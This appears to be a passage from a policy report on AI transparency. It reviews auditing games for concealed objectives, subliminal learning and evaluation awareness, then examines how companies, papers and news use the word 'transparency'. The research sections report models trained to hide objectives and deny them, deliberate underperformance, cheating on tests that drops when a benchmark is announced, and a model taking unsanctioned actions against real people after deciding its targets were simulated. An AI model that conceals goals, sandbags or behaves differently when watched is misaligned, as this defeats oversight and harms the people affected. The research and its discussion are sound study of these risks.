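### Auditing models for hidden objectives

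In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, then challenged four teams with different access to the model to identify its objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the design. The researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The model's objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, so it added chocolate to recipes even where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to conceal the beliefs.

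*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This shows that auditors can uncover such an objective, but not how much examining the model's internals helped. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that interpretability tools had helped auditors in this game trace the model's odd behaviour to the training data responsible for it. The tools' success therefore depended partly on the disclosure of that data to the auditors.

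In May 2026, Anthropic reported a new version of the game in which AI auditors examined the same kind of model without seeing that data. Auditors identified the objective 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is better evidence that a model's internals can reveal a hidden objective, but auditors that miss the objective at least 85% of the time can't certify that a model has none.

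The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure an autoencoder by the fraction of variance it explains:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many examples. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but nothing in the formula requires the description to be true. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. An autoencoder that started out with implausible descriptions achieved nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as an ordinary one, while 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

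Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and check them by other means. In one check, they recorded Opus 4.6's activation partway through a couplet. The description of that activation indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. When the difference was added at sufficient strength, the rhyme changed about half the time. A description is only a hypothesis until it passes such a test, after which it contributes to mechanistic understanding.

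### Audits of 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which made 56 models in total. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt.

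The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with only an ordinary chat interface. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used another AI system to write varied opening passages, which the model continued outside the usual chat format. This is like trying many codes on the loan form, which works if one of them happens to trigger the hidden behaviour.

Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models trained with the stronger method. Sometimes a tool revealed the right clue and the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse dictionary showed features for the input and output formats of such problems,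 but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

These results suggest that interpretability isn't the only way to expose a hidden objective. They also show that ordinary conversation with a model misses a lot, and that an auditor limited to a company's chat product couldn't use the best tool. It is hard to know how far the results apply to objectives that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model.

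*Diff Mining* instead compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after extra training. On the model from the 2025 game, it recovered individual false beliefs and their common theme, since "AI" was among the tokens whose scores had changed most. An auditor needs both versions of the model, so a company could prevent the comparison by withholding the earlier one.

Concealed abilities may be harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team examined ten models to find out which had learned to underperform deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify them. Several methods that use the models' internals showed promise, but the researchers explored those only after they knew which models were underperforming, and they caution that this is not strong evidence that the methods would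 have worked during the game.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Full disclosure of training data can also fail to reveal what a model learned from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
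2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and collect its replies.
3. They train a "student" model on those replies. The student usually starts as a copy of the model from which they made the teacher.
4. They ask the student questions related to the trait.

A student model can acquire its teacher's preference for an animal even though its new training data consists of numbers. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), this happened even when the researchers filtered out explicit references to the animal.

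A short calculation shows why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on number sequences respond to small changes in weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

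d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. To this approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves at least partly towards the teacher whenever the trait affects the numbers at all. The subject of the training data doesn't matter.

However, shared starting weights can't fully explain the effect, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found in October 2026 that it can occur between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

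Researchers have had more success looking inside the models than reading the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the activations could carry a trait. When the researchers added this direction to a teacher's activations and trained a student on the resulting data, the student gave cat-related answers about 20 times as often as the original model. Removing the direction from the training data prevented this. In November, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified acquired traits from changes in a student's weights, without using the training data.

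A regulator who read the entire list of numbers would probably learn nothing from it. A note saying that another model had generated the numbers would at least be a warning, but only the developer could supply it. Someone who thought to ask the student model about its favourite animal could also discover the trait. Internal methods are most useful for traits that nobody has thought to ask about.

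### Behaviour that changes under testing

Test results are useful only if a model behaves much the same way when people use it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that this may not hold if models recognise a test and act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

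Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can catch it mentioning that it is being tested. In a pre-release assessment in April 2026, Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so. An automated auditor put the model in difficult situations, and the researchers discarded transcripts in which the auditor's scenario or instructions mentioned testing. They then used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations just before each reply.

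The model showed signs of recognising a test in 7.6% of its turns, usually without mentioning it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts in which the company had used the model for programming, the researchers found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. In one audit, a simulated customer asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while descriptions of its activations referred to a safety evaluation.

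The researchers also tested whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. In an earlier version of the model, they suppressed three directions in its activations, related to being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. As a control, they did the same with directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and another about it leaving. Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

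This is the clearest case so far of mechanistic evidence contributing to a decision about a commercial model. The evidence suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. The measurements are still uncertain. A separate probe for test recognition agreed only weakly with the descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe what a model believes. But they also found that making the tests more realistic reduced the signs of recognition, as one would expect if the method works.

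Anthropic has since reported that newer models show more recognition of tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached a threshold meant to indicate that recognition had shaped a choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema fairly criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. A reader can't correct a test score without knowing whether recognition made the model behave better or worse.

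An experiment on behaviour alone can supply part of the answer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 had an opportunity to cheat and did so 34% of the time. When a line at the top of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The results, which peralice calls tentative, show how the model behaves when it is told about a test, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test by itself.

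A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

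The model's explanation therefore predicted its behaviour poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### The evidence compared

In the table, "experimental" means that researchers have tested whether the kind of transparency can expose the risk, and "argued" means that the case rests on reasoning. "Absent" means that none of the work discussed here provides evidence that it can. "Observed" marks real incidents.

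| Risk | Disclosure | Explanation of outputs | Mechanistic understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent or concealed conduct | Observed: searches of records found four incidents | Absent | Argued that it cannot: identical weights can have different test histories |
| Unlawful or biased decisions | Argued: comparing outcomes across groups would reveal bias | Experimental: counterfactuals exposed reliance on race | Experimental in part: researchers detected inferred traits, but not a biased loan decision |
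| Misuse of known capabilities | Experimental: developers measured and published capabilities and refusals | Absent | Absent, and usually unnecessary |
| Hidden objectives | Experimental in part: access to training data helped auditors | Experimental, but unreliable: models can learn not to confess | Experimental, with mixed results |
| Behaviour that changes under testing | Observed in part: incident reports exposed behaviour that affected real people | Experimental, but incomplete: a model may not mention that it has recognised a test | Experimental: activations showed unmentioned recognition, and suppressing it changed behaviour |

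Better interpretability tools could change most of the last column, but not its first entry.

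## Public statements and the expectations they create

When a company or politician promises transparency, listeners have to guess which of these risks it will help expose. Some speakers make this easy by saying what they would publish or study. Others switch from one meaning of the word to another within a few lines, apparently without noticing.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's proposal

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was mainly concerned with mechanistic understanding in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought that many of the risks of generative AI follow from its opacity. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power, and he bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years. He wanted the law to make companies disclose their safety and security practices,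 including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want it to require the scans themselves, because the practice was so undeveloped that legislators would not know what to ask for.

Amodei calls mechanistic understanding "interpretability" and uses "transparency" for disclosure. He also connects the two, because he expects disclosure to let companies learn from each other and to show which of them are behaving responsibly, which would push the rest to catch up. This suggests to readers that a disclosure law would speed up mechanistic understanding.

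Amodei says in his essay that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, and a company with that kind of advantage has a motive to publish little about its methods. Companies also have less incentive to understand their models if outsiders don't reward them for it, and the best-known transparency index gives no points for it.

Amodei does mix the senses in one sentence, writing that being unable to see inside models is a legal barrier to using them for mortgages, since the law requires those decisions to be explainable. American lenders must give a refused applicant a specific reason, which is an explanation of an output. Lan and colleagues report that in 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, rejected generic reasons. A lender that refused someone because of their spending had to identify the behaviour responsible. A lender can often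 do this by altering the spending record and running the model again. The law requires the reason rather than a view inside the model, but looking inside might produce more reliable reasons, so the barrier may be real in practice.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) followed in July and does not mention interpretability. It proposes that the largest developers publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, publish a system card with each model, and face legal penalties for lying about whether they follow the framework. It suggests that the threshold for inclusion could be annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

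"Transparency" means disclosure throughout this statement, but one claim is too strong. Anthropic says that publishing the framework would keep people informed "about the AI models deployed today", but a framework mostly informs them about the company's plans. They would learn more about a model from its system card, which summarises how it was tested and what the tests found.

Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) went further, saying that transparency rules give people "an idea of how the AI systems around them are working". A reader could reasonably conclude that the law would reveal how a chatbot arrives at its answers, or how a bank's network scores loans, but neither conclusion follows. Three months earlier, Amodei had written that nobody knows at any precise level how systems like the chatbot work, and a company can't publish what it doesn't know. The bank's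 supplier would probably be too small for the proposal to cover.

### Supporters of the frontier AI laws

Companies and analysts who backed the state laws on frontier models have mostly used "transparency" to mean public disclosure of safety practices. In December 2025 Anthropic praised California's SB 53 for turning practices that responsible laboratories already followed into legal duties, so that no company could quietly abandon them. But a company could still weaken its safety framework, as long as it published the weaker version.

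In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Disclosing safety procedures, tests and incidents would provide evidence for a better law later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give much the same account of SB 53: acting early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave society exposed. They expect other laws to follow. None of these writers claims that disclosure alone will stop a dangerous model.

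Amodei now thinks that relying on disclosure is no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he called for "more serious and binding regulation", modeled on the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". It proposes that independent evaluators review each large developer's tests and that governments be able to block a release. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

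By "beyond transparency", Amodei means outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Someone who remembered the 2025 essay might take the phrase to mean looking inside the models. Evaluators could use interpretability for the testing, but they could also do all of it by running the model and recording its behaviour. In that case, a government would have the power to act on a test result without anyone knowing what computation had produced it.

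### Open weights as transparency

Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, IBM and many other companies make a related claim about access in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 2026 letter. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the signatories say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas open weights let a broad community "examine their behavior" and identify vulnerabilities. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models.

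This statement is careful, and much of it is right. Outsiders who have a model's weights can study its activations and run tests they could not run through a company's chat product.

Readers may treat permission to examine a model as evidence that someone has examined it and found it safe. Orgad and colleagues write that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even for models with open weights.

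In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised a letter to President Biden. The letter said that advocates of AI safety guidelines often refer to the "black box" nature of models, but claimed that recent advances had "resolved this issue", ensuring the integrity of open-source models. The firm told the UK parliament the same thing. John Carmack, a programmer who signed the letter, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later conceded that the claim was false.

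The signatories claimed mechanistic understanding and wanted readers to conclude that open models needed less regulation. That conclusion would have been weak even if the claim had been true. If researchers could read every circuit in a model, a regulator would still need to know whether the developer had looked, what it had found, and whether it had released the model anyway.

### Claims about the AI Act in research papers

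Researchers sometimes say the law requires what they study. Orgad and colleagues state that the EU's AI Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems", but cite only a page about Article 86, which gives an affected person the right to an explanation. Two sentences later they call verification a central challenge for regulation, meaning whether interpretability can support claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms. The subject has shifted from explaining a decision to someone like a refused applicant to examining a model's internals, which Article 86 does not require.

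Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, go further. They write that governments worldwide are adopting policies that "mandate AI interpretability", and that the AI Act obliges providers to make systems interpretable to users and affected people. A few pages earlier they had defined interpretability as concerning how a model functions internally, and explainability as giving reasons for particular decisions afterwards. By those definitions, the supplier of the bank's neural network would have to make its internal workings understandable to the woman whose loan the bank refused, which nobody can currently do. (They also call the Act "proposed", a year after the EU adopted it.)

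Ramachandram and colleagues advise companies to build interpretability in from the start. That may be good advice for a lender, which can often choose a readable model, but a reader could mistake it for a legal requirement and think the Act bans neural networks in lending. The researchers also acknowledge that few regulations define a sufficient explanation, which is hard to reconcile with a clear mandate.

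The statement that the EU AI Act mandates explainability has a basis. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) identifies three layers of explanation duties for high-risk systems, from technical documentation of a system's logic and interpretability to the explanation that a deployer owes an affected person. The statement is true in the sense that somebody must explain certain decisions, but the Act doesn't require providers to use readable models or reverse-engineer the ones they have.

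Lan and colleagues' account is closer to the text of the regulations. In June 2026 they wrote that regulations set transparency requirements in terms of outcomes "while remaining agnostic to implementation methods". They find the same pattern at the US Food and Drug Administration, which emphasises clear interpretation of medical AI but does not require a mechanistic account of it. They did not find a legal mandate for mechanistic interpretability, although they work in that field and had some reason to find one.

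### A news report on fines for opaque chatbots

A news report can join separate meanings of "transparency" by putting them next to each other. *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* (Chen, 2026) covers the rules that took effect in August under Article 50 of the AI Act. It opens by correctly describing the duties to tell users that they are dealing with a machine and to label generated content. It then says that a "genuine technical problem" lies behind the regulatory pressure, and turns to black-box models, the weaknesses of SHAP and saliency maps, and mechanistic interpretability.

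Article 50 requires providers to inform users that they are talking to a chatbot, and a one-line notice is enough. A provider that passed its chatbot off as a person could be fined, even if its engineers understood every circuit in it. The headline gives the impression that a company can be fined because nobody understands its chatbot, but Article 50 does not require that understanding.

Chen also describes a separate kind of check, cryptographic proof that a particular model ran on a particular input and returned a particular output. Such a proof could help a regulator catch a company that secretly swapped one model for another. It doesn't explain why the model gave that output, and Chen points out that it doesn't make the output true. A company could buy all of this technology in response to the headline and still break the law by leaving out the notice.

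### "The law requires transparency, so dangerous models will be detected"

An optimist about disclosure laws could reason like this:

1. The law requires transparency about the most advanced models.
2. If a model is transparent, people can see whether it is dangerous.
3. Dangerous models will therefore be detected.

The first premise is true of SB 53 if "transparency" means that developers publish their safety frameworks and test results. The second is plausible if "transparency" means that people understand the model's computation. But the argument is valid only if the word has the same meaning in both premises. If it means disclosure in both, the second premise becomes the claim that people can see whether a model is dangerous once the developer has published what it knows, which is false whenever the developer doesn't know either.

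A little arithmetic shows how much a disclosure law can do. Let t be the chance that a developer's tests reveal a dangerous trait, and d the chance that the developer reports what they reveal. Outsiders then learn of the trait from the developer with probability

t × d

A well-enforced law can make a developer report everything its tests find, but outsiders still won't learn about problems the tests miss. In Anthropic's 2026 auditing game, natural language autoencoders helped auditors identify a planted objective at most 15% of the time. If a developer's tests found 15% of such objectives and it reported half of what they found, outsiders would hear about 7.5%. Full reporting would raise that to 15%.

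That example is deliberately hard, because researchers had trained the model to conceal its objective. Tests for known capabilities, such as help with a familiar chemical weapon, can do much better, and a disclosure law may be very valuable for those. Disclosure can also improve the tests. Anthropic found a fourth security incident only because it was assembling records for METR, so the prospect of an outside reader raised t as well as d. The law can therefore make detection more likely, but it does not guarantee detection, despite its title.

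### "Models are black boxes, so disclosure rules are pointless"

The pessimist's argument has the same fault in reverse:

1. Nobody can see how a large model computes its outputs.
2. Transparency rules are useful only if somebody can.
3. Transparency rules are therefore pointless.

The second premise is wrong because most of the rules require a company to report what it did, not to explain the computation. A developer knows whether it tested a model for cyberattacks, what the test showed and whether it released the model anyway.

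Versions of this argument predate chatbots. An undated post on an LSE blog says that many people consider transparency a "quixotic goal" for technology and finance firms, and that the technology press dwells on the complexity of Google's search algorithms. Complexity is a poor reason to keep a contract or a test result secret. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor commented on Amodei's essay and warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system until they fully understand it.

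The phrase is also the title of an earlier paper. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* argues that people can always understand a technology at a higher level, through its design and its operators' goals, and that systems are often opaque because powerful institutions make them so. This argument fits the bank well, since a regulator can ask why it chose a neural network and what it wanted the network to do. It fits a general-purpose model less well, because if the worry is that the model has acquired a different objective, the developer's stated goals are a poor guide to what training produced.

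The pessimist's better argument is that if tests cannot reveal a model's objectives, publishing the tests will not either, and a clean report could reassure people who ought to be worried. This is a good reason to want better tests and to want developers to say what their tests would miss, but it does not justify letting them withhold incidents.

According to Wired-Gov, a news service for government announcements, a UK parliamentary committee said in 2024 that the black box problem was perhaps the most far-reaching challenge in governing AI, because the reasons for an output may be unknowable. The committee still wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

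### Evidence that people hold these expectations

Researchers have measured the effects of explanations on people much more often than the effects of disclosure laws. The apartment and fraud experiments found that explanations can fail to improve people's judgement, and Orgad and colleagues cite 2025 work by Spillner and colleagues with similar findings.

Expertise may not protect people from being misled by inaccurate explanations of a model. Ramachandram and colleagues describe a 2023 finding by Han and colleagues that laypeople's trust depended on how faithfully an explanation represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it agreed with what they already knew. If that holds generally, a doctor could be persuaded by an inaccurate explanation because it agrees with what they learned in medical training.

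Claims of other harms rest on argument rather than measurement. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. Her bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. But the bank's explanation applied to a 32-year-old earning $50,000, and a sufficiently irregular model could refuse her at 34 even with $14,000 in the bank. She naturally but wrongly concluded from a true explanation that reaching $14,000 would guarantee her the loan.

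Günther and colleagues want providers to attach a card stating how far an explanation can be trusted. They made one for a simple model trained on German credit records. The card advises an applicant to save 100 marks and states that the advice holds for any larger sum if she doesn't open a checking account, but that changing jobs could alter the decision. Their example shows that an applicant could make the mistaken inference, but not how many real applicants do.

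There is even less evidence about disclosure laws. In its response to a draft report from a working group set up by California's governor, Anthropic listed increased consumer trust among the benefits of transparency. This is a prediction, and more trust would be a benefit only if the companies deserved it. None of the work discussed here tested what the public thinks a transparency law does, or whether people would feel safer after hearing that one had passed. A fairly inexpensive survey could test this by describing SB 53 to one group as a transparency law and to another as a law on publishing safety documents, then asking both how likely it is that a dangerous model would be caught.

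In the 2023 letter, signatories used a claim about models' internals to argue about rules for developers. It is the clearest case of people defending a policy with the wrong sense of "transparency". It is not known whether the letter changed any official's mind. The AI Act's exemption for open models rests on a similar confusion, though legislators might have adopted the exemption without it.

### Whether the word is only shorthand

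Many of these speakers would reply that they know the difference, and Amodei plainly does. Orgad and colleagues write that the AI Act mandates explainability, but they also cite Lipton's distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation in the same paper. Experts often abbreviate, and a policy specialist who hears "transparency legislation" will think of system cards and incident reports, so objecting to every use of the phrase would be pedantic.

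This reply works when the audience knows what the abbreviation stands for. Readers of a headline usually don't, and neither does a compliance officer who reads in a research paper that the law requires interpretable models. The 2023 letter also shows the risk of assuming too much knowledge. Its signatories included experienced programmers and investors, yet it still went to a president with the false sentence in it.

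One way to tell whether "transparency" is being used as shorthand or confusingly is to replace it with a more specific phrase. Amodei's argument is unchanged if "transparency legislation" becomes "legislation requiring companies to publish their safety practices". If Chen's headline were reworded in the same way, it would be about fines for chatbots that don't tell users they are chatbots, and the paragraphs about black boxes would no longer be relevant to it.
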